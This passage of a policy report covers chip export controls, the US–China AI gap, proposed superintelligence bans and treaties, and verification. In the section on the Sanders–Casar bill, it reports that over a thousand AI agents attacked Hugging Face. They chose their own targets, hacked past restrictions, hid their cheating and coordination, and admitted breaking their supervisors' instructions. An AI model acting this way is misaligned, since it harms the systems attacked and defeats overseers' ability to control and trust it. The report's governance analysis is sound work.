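Congress may soon write stricter controls into the annual defence bill, which it has passed every year for more than half a century. By October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version, as Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, note. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed adding the chip measures on the day of Huang's hearing (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)). Faisal describes three:

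- The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, restrict remote access, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment by companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron, and give allied governments 150 days to adopt matching controls. Companies would need American permission to service restricted machines in China.

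Location tracking is technically plausible. A server at a known place can send a chip a signal and time the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds proves the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The same technique might help states check compliance with a treaty.

The MATCH Act depends on allies giving up revenue. ASML expects about 20% of its sales this year to come from China. By 4 December, negotiators had replaced the bill's ban on servicing with a permit requirement, but Congress had not voted on the final version.

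### How far behind China is

The controls have probably limited Chinese training compute. The research group Epoch AI estimates that several leading Chinese models of 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, each took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Its more speculative estimates for American models are roughly 15 to 120 times as high, at 6.6 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4.

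The gap in ability is much smaller. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index and measures the gap in months:

1. Take the score of the best Chinese model on a given day.
2. Find the last day on which the best American model scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal.
3. Count the time between the two dates.

In mid-December 2025, no Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3, which came out in April, so China was about eight months behind. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the gap averaged seven months. It was widest, at 14 months, in May 2024, just before a Chinese model first beat GPT-4, and it never fell below four months.

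Scores rise in jumps as new models come out, so a Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as an American one. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 points out that the measured time gap depends on whether one counts from the American model scoring just above the Chinese one or just below it, and prefers to fit smooth trend lines. Epoch AI in effect counts from the model above, which came out later, so it probably understates the gap slightly.

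Estimates from 2026 vary more. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind in April. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the four-month figure is also a rough guide to the gap between the US and China.

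Those four months corresponded to 8 points on Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI had earlier found that the frontier was rising by 14 points a year, and at that rate 8 points would take about seven months. If the frontier is now rising faster, a four-month lead corresponds to more points than it did a year ago.

Other widely quoted figures make the gap look tiny. Caixin Global (2026) cites 2.7% from Stanford's AI Index. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence analysts put it at 6% in June, down from 9% in May. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3% in October. Such percentages are poor measures of how far behind a model is in time or how dangerous it is. On a chess-style rating scale, a model rated 1,460 is 2.7% below one rated 1,500 and would lose about 56% of their contests. Adding 1,000 to every rating would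 shrink the gap to 1.6% without changing those results.

Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones also depend on which ability people test. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Axios wrote in *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) that it had "all but erased" the American lead, citing tests of how well models build web pages. Analysts quoted in Shen's *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (2026) thought it could narrow the gap to weeks. British and American government evaluators then found it far behind on offensive hacking, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, although CAISI, the American evaluator, cautions that the model's score came from a single set of 41 tasks. By late November, Ahmed thought Chinese models could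 fall up to nine months behind, according to *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026).

The overall lead over China seems to be about four to nine months. Nobody knows how long it would be without the controls. But the lead is no larger than in 2024, despite four years of restrictions and China's much smaller supply of compute, so much of China's progress must come from something other than chips.

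### Cheaper training and shrinking thresholds

Better methods let developers reach a given ability with less compute each year. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take about 3.7 × 10²⁴ after three years, which is below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

Threefold is close to the best published estimate. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a likely range of five to 14. This gives:

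| Compute needed halves every | Fall per year | 10²⁶ task after three years | Falls below 10²⁵ after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8 times | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 47 months |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 27 months |
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 6.8 × 10²³ | 17 months |

As a rough check, Epoch AI's figures show that Google's Gemma 3 27B, released in March 2025, scored at least as well as the original GPT-4 had two years earlier, with about a ninth of the training compute. That is also a threefold improvement in efficiency each year. Both estimates predate 2026, when METR found pretraining loss falling about seven times faster at OpenAI. Training efficiency may therefore be improving faster now, but using more compute can also lower loss.

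The price of using a model has also fallen steeply, but that price depends on the cost of running the finished model, including chips and electricity, and on the company's profit margin. A model that is cheap to use may have been very expensive to train, and the legal thresholds are based only on training.

Compute thresholds still cover the newest and largest models, because developers use efficiency gains to train better models with even more compute. But as the compute needed for a given level of ability falls, models with that ability can drop below the threshold. GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train, enough for the EU to presume systemic risk. Kimi K2 Thinking scored far higher with a fifth of that compute and falls below the EU's threshold. California's threshold of 10²⁶ has the same weakness. Developers also differ greatly in how much compute they use to reach similar ability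 at any one time. DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3 came out within a month of each other in early 2025 with nearly equal scores, though Grok 3 used almost 90 times as much compute.

Chip controls become less effective in the same way. Suppose a Chinese developer always has a tenth of its American rival's compute, and each year both triple their compute and become 2.8 times as efficient. Effective compute then grows about 8.5-fold a year, so the Chinese developer reaches its rival's current level in about 13 months. The measured lag is shorter, probably because Chinese developers also copy from American models and use smuggled or rented chips.

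### Distillation and open weights

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. A developer sends a strong model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers, which takes far less compute than developing the same abilities from scratch. Anthropic found 16 million such exchanges, which suggests that Chinese developers do this on a large scale. Export controls on chips can't prevent it, so American companies have to find and close the accounts used for it.

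A student model trained by copying usually stays somewhat behind its teacher, and it learns little about subjects the teacher refuses to discuss. American companies block many requests for attack code, which leaves less of it to copy. This could be why Kimi K3 did so much worse at hacking, and The Decoder suggests distillation as a possible explanation.

Open-weight releases weaken the controls further, because people who download a model don't need the compute that trained it. Before the end of July, Moonshot posted Kimi K3's weights for anyone to use, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. At half a byte per parameter, the model's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes, which would fit in the memory of about 18 H100s. The model is too large for a home computer, but a criminal group could rent that many chips cheaply, and the number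 is far below the 760 or so at which the November rule applies.

The evaluators also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with exploits or hacking operations. If open models stay about four months behind, a dangerous ability that appears first in a closely guarded American model could be available for download within the year. By then a chip embargo against China would make little difference to who could use that ability. The AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled exports of some closed models' weights, but the November rule removed that category.

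### Training across sites and Chinese chipmaking

Developers normally train large models in one place because the chips must exchange data constantly. By 2023, Google had trained a large Gemini model across several data centres connected by very fast links. *DiLoCo* (Douillard et al., Google DeepMind, 2023) showed with small language models that eight groups of chips could work separately for long stretches and exchange results 500 times less often, with no loss of quality. If this works well for frontier models, a developer could spread a training run over many modest sites, each too small to attract attention.

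BIS has partly anticipated this by counting "linked data centers" together toward its threshold. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities that share resources and balance workloads as one. Officials would find it harder to apply this rule to a customer that rents from ten unrelated operators and links the facilities itself. Nanos and colleagues also note that Chinese companies may legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

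China's own chips are a slower threat to the controls, but possibly a more lasting one. If China develops a full supply chain of its own, the United States will no longer be able to withhold much. Without EUV machines, though, Chinese factories have to print fine patterns in several passes on older equipment, which raises costs and ruins more chips. The MATCH Act targets this stage, since the older machines need regular servicing and spare parts. Chinese factories are also short of high-bandwidth memory. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype EUV machine, but it had not yet made a working chip.

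### Whether controls buy time or speed up the race

Supporters say the controls give American developers and lawmakers time to be careful. This is supported by the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a longer lead lets the leader be more careful. With enmity at 0.5, chip controls that raised the lead from 0.3 to 0.4 would raise the leader's safety level from 0.6 to 0.8.

Critics reply that an embargo makes China more hostile and more determined to make its own chips. In July, Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that Beijing had denounced the measures in the defence bill. In the model, such a reaction would raise e. If the controls convinced Beijing that the United States would use a lead to hold China down, and e rose from 0.5 to 0.67, the leader's safety level would return to 0.6. The controls make the race safer only if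 they increase the lead by a larger proportion than the rival's fear of losing.

There is little direct evidence on which effect is larger. China's refusal of the H200 suggests that it now puts its own chip industry ahead of quick access to compute, and the controls very likely strengthened that preference. But Beijing had made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal by 2015, long before the controls, so they can't be the only cause. China's drive to make its own chips also doesn't prove that Chinese developers are taking fewer precautions with their models.

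The case for buying time also depends on someone using it. Congress has passed no law on frontier safety in the four years since the first controls, and American developers have mostly used their lead to build stronger models. Anthropic's six-week delay is a small exception. A lead of four to nine months is too short to write a law like the EU's, which took three years, but long enough for a 90-day test or waiting period under a law already in force. Even that would use up most of a four-month lead.

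The United States could also offer to ease the controls in return for safety rules that bind both countries. The January licences did not do this, because they set no conditions on how Chinese developers trained or tested their models. A future offer would be worth less to Beijing as China's own chips improve.

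## Proposals to ban superintelligence by law and treaty

Many people who think nobody could govern a superintelligence want governments to forbid building one. Chip controls can slow a rival, but they don't commit anyone to stop. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be built safely and the public strongly supports building it. The signatories ranged from the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon.

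A ban could work even if the technical claim is true, because it would apply to companies and their staff. It would still need a clear definition of which AI is illegal and a way to detect secret violations by governments.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, has worked out one of the more detailed plans. The March 2025 version of *Keep the Future Human* rejects "human-level" as a legal line because it doesn't specify which humans or which abilities. Aguirre looks instead for three properties: autonomy, generality and intelligence. A self-driving car is strong in autonomy, GPT-4 in generality, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, in intelligence. He considers AI most dangerous when one system is strong in all three, and his rules get stricter as the properties combine:

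| System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| Strong in none | No requirement | No requirement |
| Strong in one | No requirement | Depends on risk and use |
| Strong in two | Register with the government | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| Strong in all three | Government approves a safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees a limit on the risk, plus an off-switch nobody can remove |
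| Above either compute cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

A safety case is a developer's documented argument that a system is safe enough for its intended use. Aguirre wants it to include numbers, as in aviation, where engineers calculate how often a part will fail and justify the figure.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 would probably belong in the fourth row. They chose targets nobody had given them, ran on a general-purpose model and hacked well enough to get in. So this scheme would require government approval before companies trained more models like the leading ones of 2026, but it wouldn't ban them. A company couldn't easily avoid this requirement by selling a model as a chatbot, because Aguirre counts a system as passive only if it would remain largely unable to act on its own after modest modification, and developers routinely turn chatbots into agents.

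He expects people to lose little by stopping short of superintelligence. AlphaFold was trained with about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, so some very useful AI is far below any cap he proposes. He accepts that cures for some diseases would come later, which he considers a real loss. But people could still build more powerful systems once they knew how to do so safely, whereas a fatal mistake would be permanent.

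### Aguirre's compute caps

Two caps on computation are meant to prevent superintelligence. No AI system could use more than 10²⁷ operations in total or run faster than 10²⁰ operations a second. The speed cap matters because a system that works far faster than its overseers could do something harmful before they noticed. An H100 chip does roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so about 100,000 of them could run one system under the speed cap.

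No developer had used 10²⁷ operations on a model when Aguirre wrote. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used half that amount on Grok 4 a few months later.

The total includes every computation that could have affected the system's output. If a developer distils a small model from a large one, the large model's training counts too. This closes a loophole on paper, but an inspector would still have to discover the distillation, which American companies have trouble detecting even on their own servers.

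Aguirre sketches how the caps could come into force:

1. The US government asks every company that operates in the country or uses American-made chips to stop training runs that might exceed the cap. It tells other countries that the pause may end if they don't follow.
2. Within about a year, companies must register all training runs above 10²⁵ operations. Chips in large clusters need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep working.
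3. The United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips create an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites.
4. The chips also report to this agency, which can lower the cap if training becomes more efficient, or raise it if developers can prove their systems safe.

The first step takes the race into account, because a country that can end its pause risks only part of its lead. Aguirre also admits the main weakness of the caps, which is that a fixed limit may not stay useful for long. He cites a finding that the compute needed for a given performance in image recognition fell 2.5-fold a year. If the same held for the most capable AI, a system that takes 10²⁷ operations today would take 10²⁴ in about seven and a half years.

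### Strict liability

A parliament may need years to set up a regulator, so Aguirre would use the courts in the meantime. In most American negligence cases, an injured person has to show that someone was careless. Under strict liability, which courts apply to explosives and wild animals, whoever keeps the dangerous thing pays for the harm even if they were careful. Aguirre would apply strict liability to AI that is highly autonomous, general and capable.

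Liability would also be joint and several, so someone harmed by an AI system could claim the full amount from its developer or from the company hosting it, and the companies would then split the cost. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and could face criminal charges in the worst cases. A judge could order a company to stop training a model that endangered the public.

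A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive or safe, or that it used at most a tenth of the compute the caps allow. This would reward companies for designing safer systems without officials having to tell them how.

The threat of liability is weakest for the largest disasters, because a company can't pay more than it owns. A company worth $100 billion that caused $2 trillion of damage could pay at most 5% of it, and if humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to sue. Aguirre agrees that liability is the wrong tool for large-scale risks and wants to use regulation instead.

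### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, wants much lower limits. In November 2025, Aaron Scher and three colleagues there published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would forbid anyone to train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations. Developers could use between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations only under monitoring. Further training of an existing model would have a separate limit of 10²³ operations, since a developer can make a finished model much more capable with relatively little compute.

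People could keep using today's AI, but even GPT-4 would be some twenty times over the limit if a company trained it again.

Owners would have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and move it to a monitored site. A cluster of 16 H100s, the largest that could go unregistered, would need about five years at 40% of its top speed to reach the main limit of 10²⁴ operations, but less than three weeks to reach 10²². Inspectors would also watch chip factories, so that new chips went straight onto the register.

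The treaty would also ban some research, including work on more efficient training, because the low limit of 10²⁴ operations would lose its effect if researchers kept finding ways to do more with them. But a ban on research is far harder to enforce than a limit on chips. Developing a promising idea may take only a few people and a whiteboard, and much of the research also serves harmless purposes.

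If a state refused to comply, the coalition could begin with measures such as trade restrictions and, as a last resort, disable that state's data centres by force. Scher and colleagues think the treaty would have been enough to prevent superintelligence if states had adopted it when the paper was written, but acknowledge that the political will didn't exist. They therefore consider a ban technically feasible for now, but politically infeasible until governments become more alarmed.

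### The Sanders–Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill would permanently ban both AI that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks and AI able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

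A separate pause would stop work on AI trained with 10²⁵ operations or more. It would start at once and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Any company building or selling advanced AI would then need a charter from the department. Companies would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release, as Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes.

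The proposed penalties are much heavier than those in any American AI law. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from early September, Sanders and Casar proposed up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. They compared the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The new department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, though if Yampolskiy is right, it could do so only before anyone switched the system on.

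The department would have to work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence, but the pause wouldn't depend on them. Casar told reporters that some people, including some in the tech industry, objected to a mandatory domestic pause without such an agreement. The AI researcher Gary Marcus supports an AI agency and thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, even for several years. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) opposes a permanent ban by one country alone.

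The pause could easily outlast America's lead over China, which is about four to nine months. Congress would have to fund the new department, the Senate would have to confirm its head, and writing federal rules often takes more than a year. Aguirre's plan lets the government end a pause if other countries don't join, but under this bill, when the pause ends depends on how fast the department can hire people and write rules.

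ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) reported that several employees of leading AI companies, including an OpenAI safety researcher, had endorsed the bill, but that it was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Trump had told the UN General Assembly that week that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". He had said he would use "superintelligence" to mean AI in general. In the race model, a government that believes this has a high e and would need strong assurances about its rivals before it stopped.

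### Whether the bill would ban today's models

The bill also bans any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them. Five of the traits can be compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two OpenAI models behind the Hugging Face attack:

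| Precursor trait | Does GPT-5.6 Sol have it? |
|---|---|
| Can get round restrictions to hack into computers | Yes, as the attack showed |
| Can deceive people | Very probably, since the agents tried to hide what they were doing |
| Can automate or greatly accelerate AI research | Probably, depending on what "greatly" means |
| Can help with the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | Possibly |
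| Can modify its own functions | Unclear |

The evidence of deception is fairly direct. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand agents took part in the attack, tried to hide their cheating and coordination, and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions. Since 2025, OpenAI has applied its "High" biological safeguards to leading models as a precaution against weapons use, though it was not certain the models needed them.

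A single trait is enough to trigger the ban, so on a plain reading the bill would outlaw a model that is already in use. Reason, a libertarian magazine, reaches the same conclusion from the sponsors' press release, which says that today's models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. It also notes that the criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations. The ban extends to possession, so it might apply to someone who downloaded an open-weight model that is good at hacking.

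The main definition of superintelligence is less clear. The summary of 3 September covered AI that could "match or exceed" people across "a broad range" of domains or tasks. When the sponsors introduced the bill three weeks later, they had narrowed this to AI that exceeds people in most domains or tasks. This still leaves open whether "people" means average adults or experts. Today's best models would beat an average adult at most written tasks, but they remain worse than good professionals at open-ended research.

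Congress could fix much of this by setting a level for each trait. Company safety frameworks already distinguish a model that helps a novice slightly from one that could replace an expert. For AI research, a statute could base the level on how much faster a lab progresses with a model than without it, which METR has begun to estimate. Reason reports that METR found Anthropic's models improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research. A law could forbid companies to use models that speed up research more than, say, fivefold.

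Casar seems open to something narrower. In November he proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement that he thought some Republicans might support.

### How inspectors could check

The lower the compute limit, the harder it is to catch someone breaking it. Suppose that an H100 runs at 40% of its top speed and needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including cooling. To reach each proposed limit within a year, a secret project would need roughly:

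| Limit | Proposal | H100s | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | Aguirre's cap | 80,000 | 120–160 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ | Sanders–Casar pause | 800 | 1.2–1.6 megawatts |
| 10²⁴ | MIRI's treaty | 80 | 120–160 kilowatts |

Aguirre's limit is much easier to check, because a site large enough to reach it needs heavy electrical equipment and is visible from space, while eighty chips would fit in a few racks in an office building. But it also lets developers get closer to superintelligence before anyone stops them.

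Inspectors could combine several methods:

| Method | What it detects | What it misses | Available in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | New chips that go missing after they leave the factory | Chips sold or smuggled earlier; what the chips are used for | No international registry |
| Data-centre inspection | Undeclared sites, and forbidden training at declared ones | Small sites; work that stops before a visit | Satellite images, yes; international inspectors, no |
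| On-chip mechanisms | A chip's location, its links to other chips and how much it computes | Older chips; tampering by the owner | Partly |
| Intelligence | Large purchases, power use, private messages | Small or well-guarded projects | Yes, but states seldom share it |
| Whistleblowers | Secret aims and banned research | Projects whose staff are loyal or afraid | Some national protections; none under a treaty |

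A chip registry would start with a serious gap, because the estimate by Nanos and colleagues implies that China already has at least 750,000 smuggled Nvidia chips. Even if they were only as fast as H100s, 1% of them could reach MIRI's limit in three or four days. The treaty's members would have to find most of these chips before anyone could rely on the registry.

On-chip mechanisms are attractive because they would work between inspections. Aguirre describes a chip that connects only to others on an approved list, which would limit how many could train a model together. Another would run for a fixed amount of computation, then stop until it received a new licence. A third would produce cryptographic proof of the code, data and compute used in a training run. He notes that phones already use similar security features to reject unapproved software. Nvidia has built optional software that can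 estimate where its chips are, but nobody has shown that metering or proof of training can withstand a determined government.

A state breaking the treaty would have the chips in its own buildings, where its best engineers could take them apart. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD server processors with equipment that cost less than $1,000, and used the keys to bypass protections on Nvidia's AI chips. Tamper-proof cases and surprise inspections would help, because the owner would then have to deceive inspectors as well as defeat the hardware's protections.

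*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of checks, from security features in chips to whistleblower programmes. The layers make cheating harder because a government would have to defeat all of them. If six fully independent checks each had a 30% chance of catching a secret project, at least one would catch it 88% of the time. Baker and colleagues caution that nobody has yet built or thoroughly tested many of the tools.

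### What arms control suggests

Nuclear weapons have spread less than many people expected. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 helped, as did American security guarantees to allies who might otherwise have built their own bombs.

The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, also limited their own arsenals while remaining hostile. Their first agreements, in 1972, relied mostly on satellites for verification, because missile silos are hard to hide. New START, in force from 2011, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, and together they carried out more than 300. But inspections stopped during the pandemic and never resumed, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

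Nuclear inspections have failed in two different ways. In the 1980s, IAEA inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material Iraq had declared, while Iraq worked secretly on a bomb, partly in other buildings at the same complex. The world learned how far the program had got only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The IAEA then gained the right to visit undeclared sites and test for traces of nuclear material in countries that agree to it. In North Korea, inspectors did find in 1992 that the country's plutonium samples didn't match its declaration, but other governments failed to make it comply, and it tested a bomb in 2006.

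The Biological Weapons Convention shows how a ban without inspections can fail. It opened for signature in 1972 and banned the development and stockpiling of biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed it and soon afterwards greatly expanded its secret programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people, many of them at Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug developer. When anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

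Ken Alibek, another senior scientist who left for the United States, later said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. Inspections might have shown them they were wrong. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan to add inspections, arguing that they would miss violations and expose the secrets of American laboratories and drug companies. AI companies would no doubt raise the same objection about their models.

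For now, frontier AI is more like a nuclear programme than a biological one, since it needs rare equipment, a lot of electricity and large buildings. As training becomes more efficient, frontier AI will come to resemble biology, where dangerous work can look like the work of an ordinary laboratory. So a treaty based on chips would work best if states signed it soon.

Late detection may also be more dangerous with AI. The failure to stop North Korea from building a bomb was serious, but other countries could still deter it from using the weapon. If a secret project produced a superintelligence that nobody could control, finding out a year later would be too late. Inspectors would have to catch the project during training, which might last only a few months.

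### Threatening sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think states can restrain one another without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, they argue that a great power would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let that rival gain dominance through AI. Since each side knows this, neither should try to get far ahead. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

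Under the plan in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a state that wanted to stop a rival's AI project would begin by spying on it. The state could then have insiders damage the work, attack the data centre's computers or power supply, and finally bomb the building. To keep such a conflict limited, the paper recommends that states explain in advance what would provoke an attack and build data centres away from cities.

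Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, doubted that this would work. Nobody can say when an AI project becomes threatening enough to attack, whereas a nuclear attack is unmistakable. A rival might strike too early on a false alarm, or wait too long because its spies had missed the decisive advance, which was an algorithm. Sabotage may also achieve little, since a company with copies of its model elsewhere can carry on after losing a data centre. The RAND analysts Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr also found the comparison with nuclear deterrence weak, and warned that the strategy could make conflict more likely.

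Iran's nuclear programme gives some idea of what sabotage and bombing can achieve. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran soon replaced them. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites and did a lot of damage. Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and inspectors could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

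MIRI's treaty would also ultimately allow force, but only after a state had broken a publicly known limit, which makes a mistaken attack less likely. A threat of sabotage may still help persuade states to negotiate, because a government that expects a rival to bomb an illegal project has less to gain from starting one. Neither approach works without good information about what the other side is doing.

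### Who would hold the off-switch

A body that can detect and stop every large training run would have a lot of power. Aguirre concedes that his system looks a lot like nationalising computation within a country. Whoever controlled the licences could, in principle, shut down a political opponent's servers or allow only favoured companies to build strong models. He still prefers his system to a government taking over the most powerful AI itself, and he expects uncontrolled development to concentrate power much more than his system would.

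His plan has some protections. Only large clusters would report, the chips could send usage figures without revealing the data or the model, and outsiders could inspect the reporting software. *A Narrow Path*, which he also supports, would go further by placing all frontier development in a single international institution. Inspectors would have fewer places to watch, but one organisation would control the most capable models.

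China has already shown how it might react to chips that can be controlled remotely. In July 2025, after American lawmakers proposed location tracking for chips, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia and asked whether its H20 chips contained backdoors. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors or kill switches and shouldn't have any.

Aguirre suggests that chips could require signatures from several governors, so that no government could license a forbidden training run by itself. If both Washington and Beijing had to sign, each could be sure that the other wasn't secretly approving one. But each could also stop the other's legal data centres, including those that hospitals and banks relied on, by refusing to sign. If signatures from any three of five governors were enough, no government could stop a data centre by itself, though the two rivals would first have to agree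 on the other three governors.

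## The US–China dialogue on superintelligence

Any treaty on frontier AI would need to include the United States and China, because nearly all the leading developers are based there. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to open a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. The White House calls the talks a dialogue on "super intelligence", its term for AI of every kind.

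### Talks before September 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and agreed that people should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both countries gave up little by agreeing, since neither was known to be planning to let AI make that decision. Neither can inspect the other's command systems to check that it is keeping the promise.

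Donald Trump's state visit to Beijing in May 2026 put AI back on the agenda. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, said the visit had moved AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for dialogue and called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. Stanford's DigiChina project asked specialists in science and technology relations for their views, and its summary in *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* called the promise of the new channels uncertain.

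### What the leaders agreed in September

The weekend before Xi's return visit to Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials for trade talks. According to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), the American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. China's commerce ministry later said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue at these talks, as part of their regular trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

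Attaching AI safety to trade talks has advantages, because trade negotiators already meet often and could in principle exchange relief from chip controls for safety rules. But a quarrel over tariffs could then interrupt the safety talks too. Something similar happened in July 2024, when China suspended talks on nuclear arms control to protest American arms sales to Taiwan.

Xi and Trump met at the White House on 24 September. According to Xinhua's *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-U.S. ties* (2026), Xi said that the two countries compete in AI but have even more reason to cooperate, and that they should keep AI under human control and not "guard against each other". Trump also spoke in favour of dialogue. But he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition*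 (2026).

The White House announced the results in a fact sheet late the next evening, and China's state news agency published a short text a few hours later, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The two versions differ mainly in what they call the technology:

| | White House fact sheet | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence", which it says both sides agreed to use | "Artificial intelligence" |
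| Purpose of the dialogue | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next round | By November | In November |
| New channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI-related incidents" |
| Definition of an incident | None | None |

Xinhua's text does not mention an agreement on the name, and Chinese officials kept using the term "AI". When Bessent used the new term, "superintelligence", in November, the Chinese-language broadcaster Phoenix TV put it in quotation marks in its headline (*贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”*, 2026).

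The difference in names probably does little harm for now, because both governments clearly mean the AI that exists today. It could matter if they ever wrote binding rules. If those rules defined "superintelligence" as researchers do, a channel for superintelligence incidents would go unused until somebody built a superintelligence, and by then a warning might come too late.

### What happened in November

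The two governments had promised another round by November but were vague about the arrangements. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, told the reporter to ask the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*.

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them, ChinaTechNews.com reports. He also said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue.

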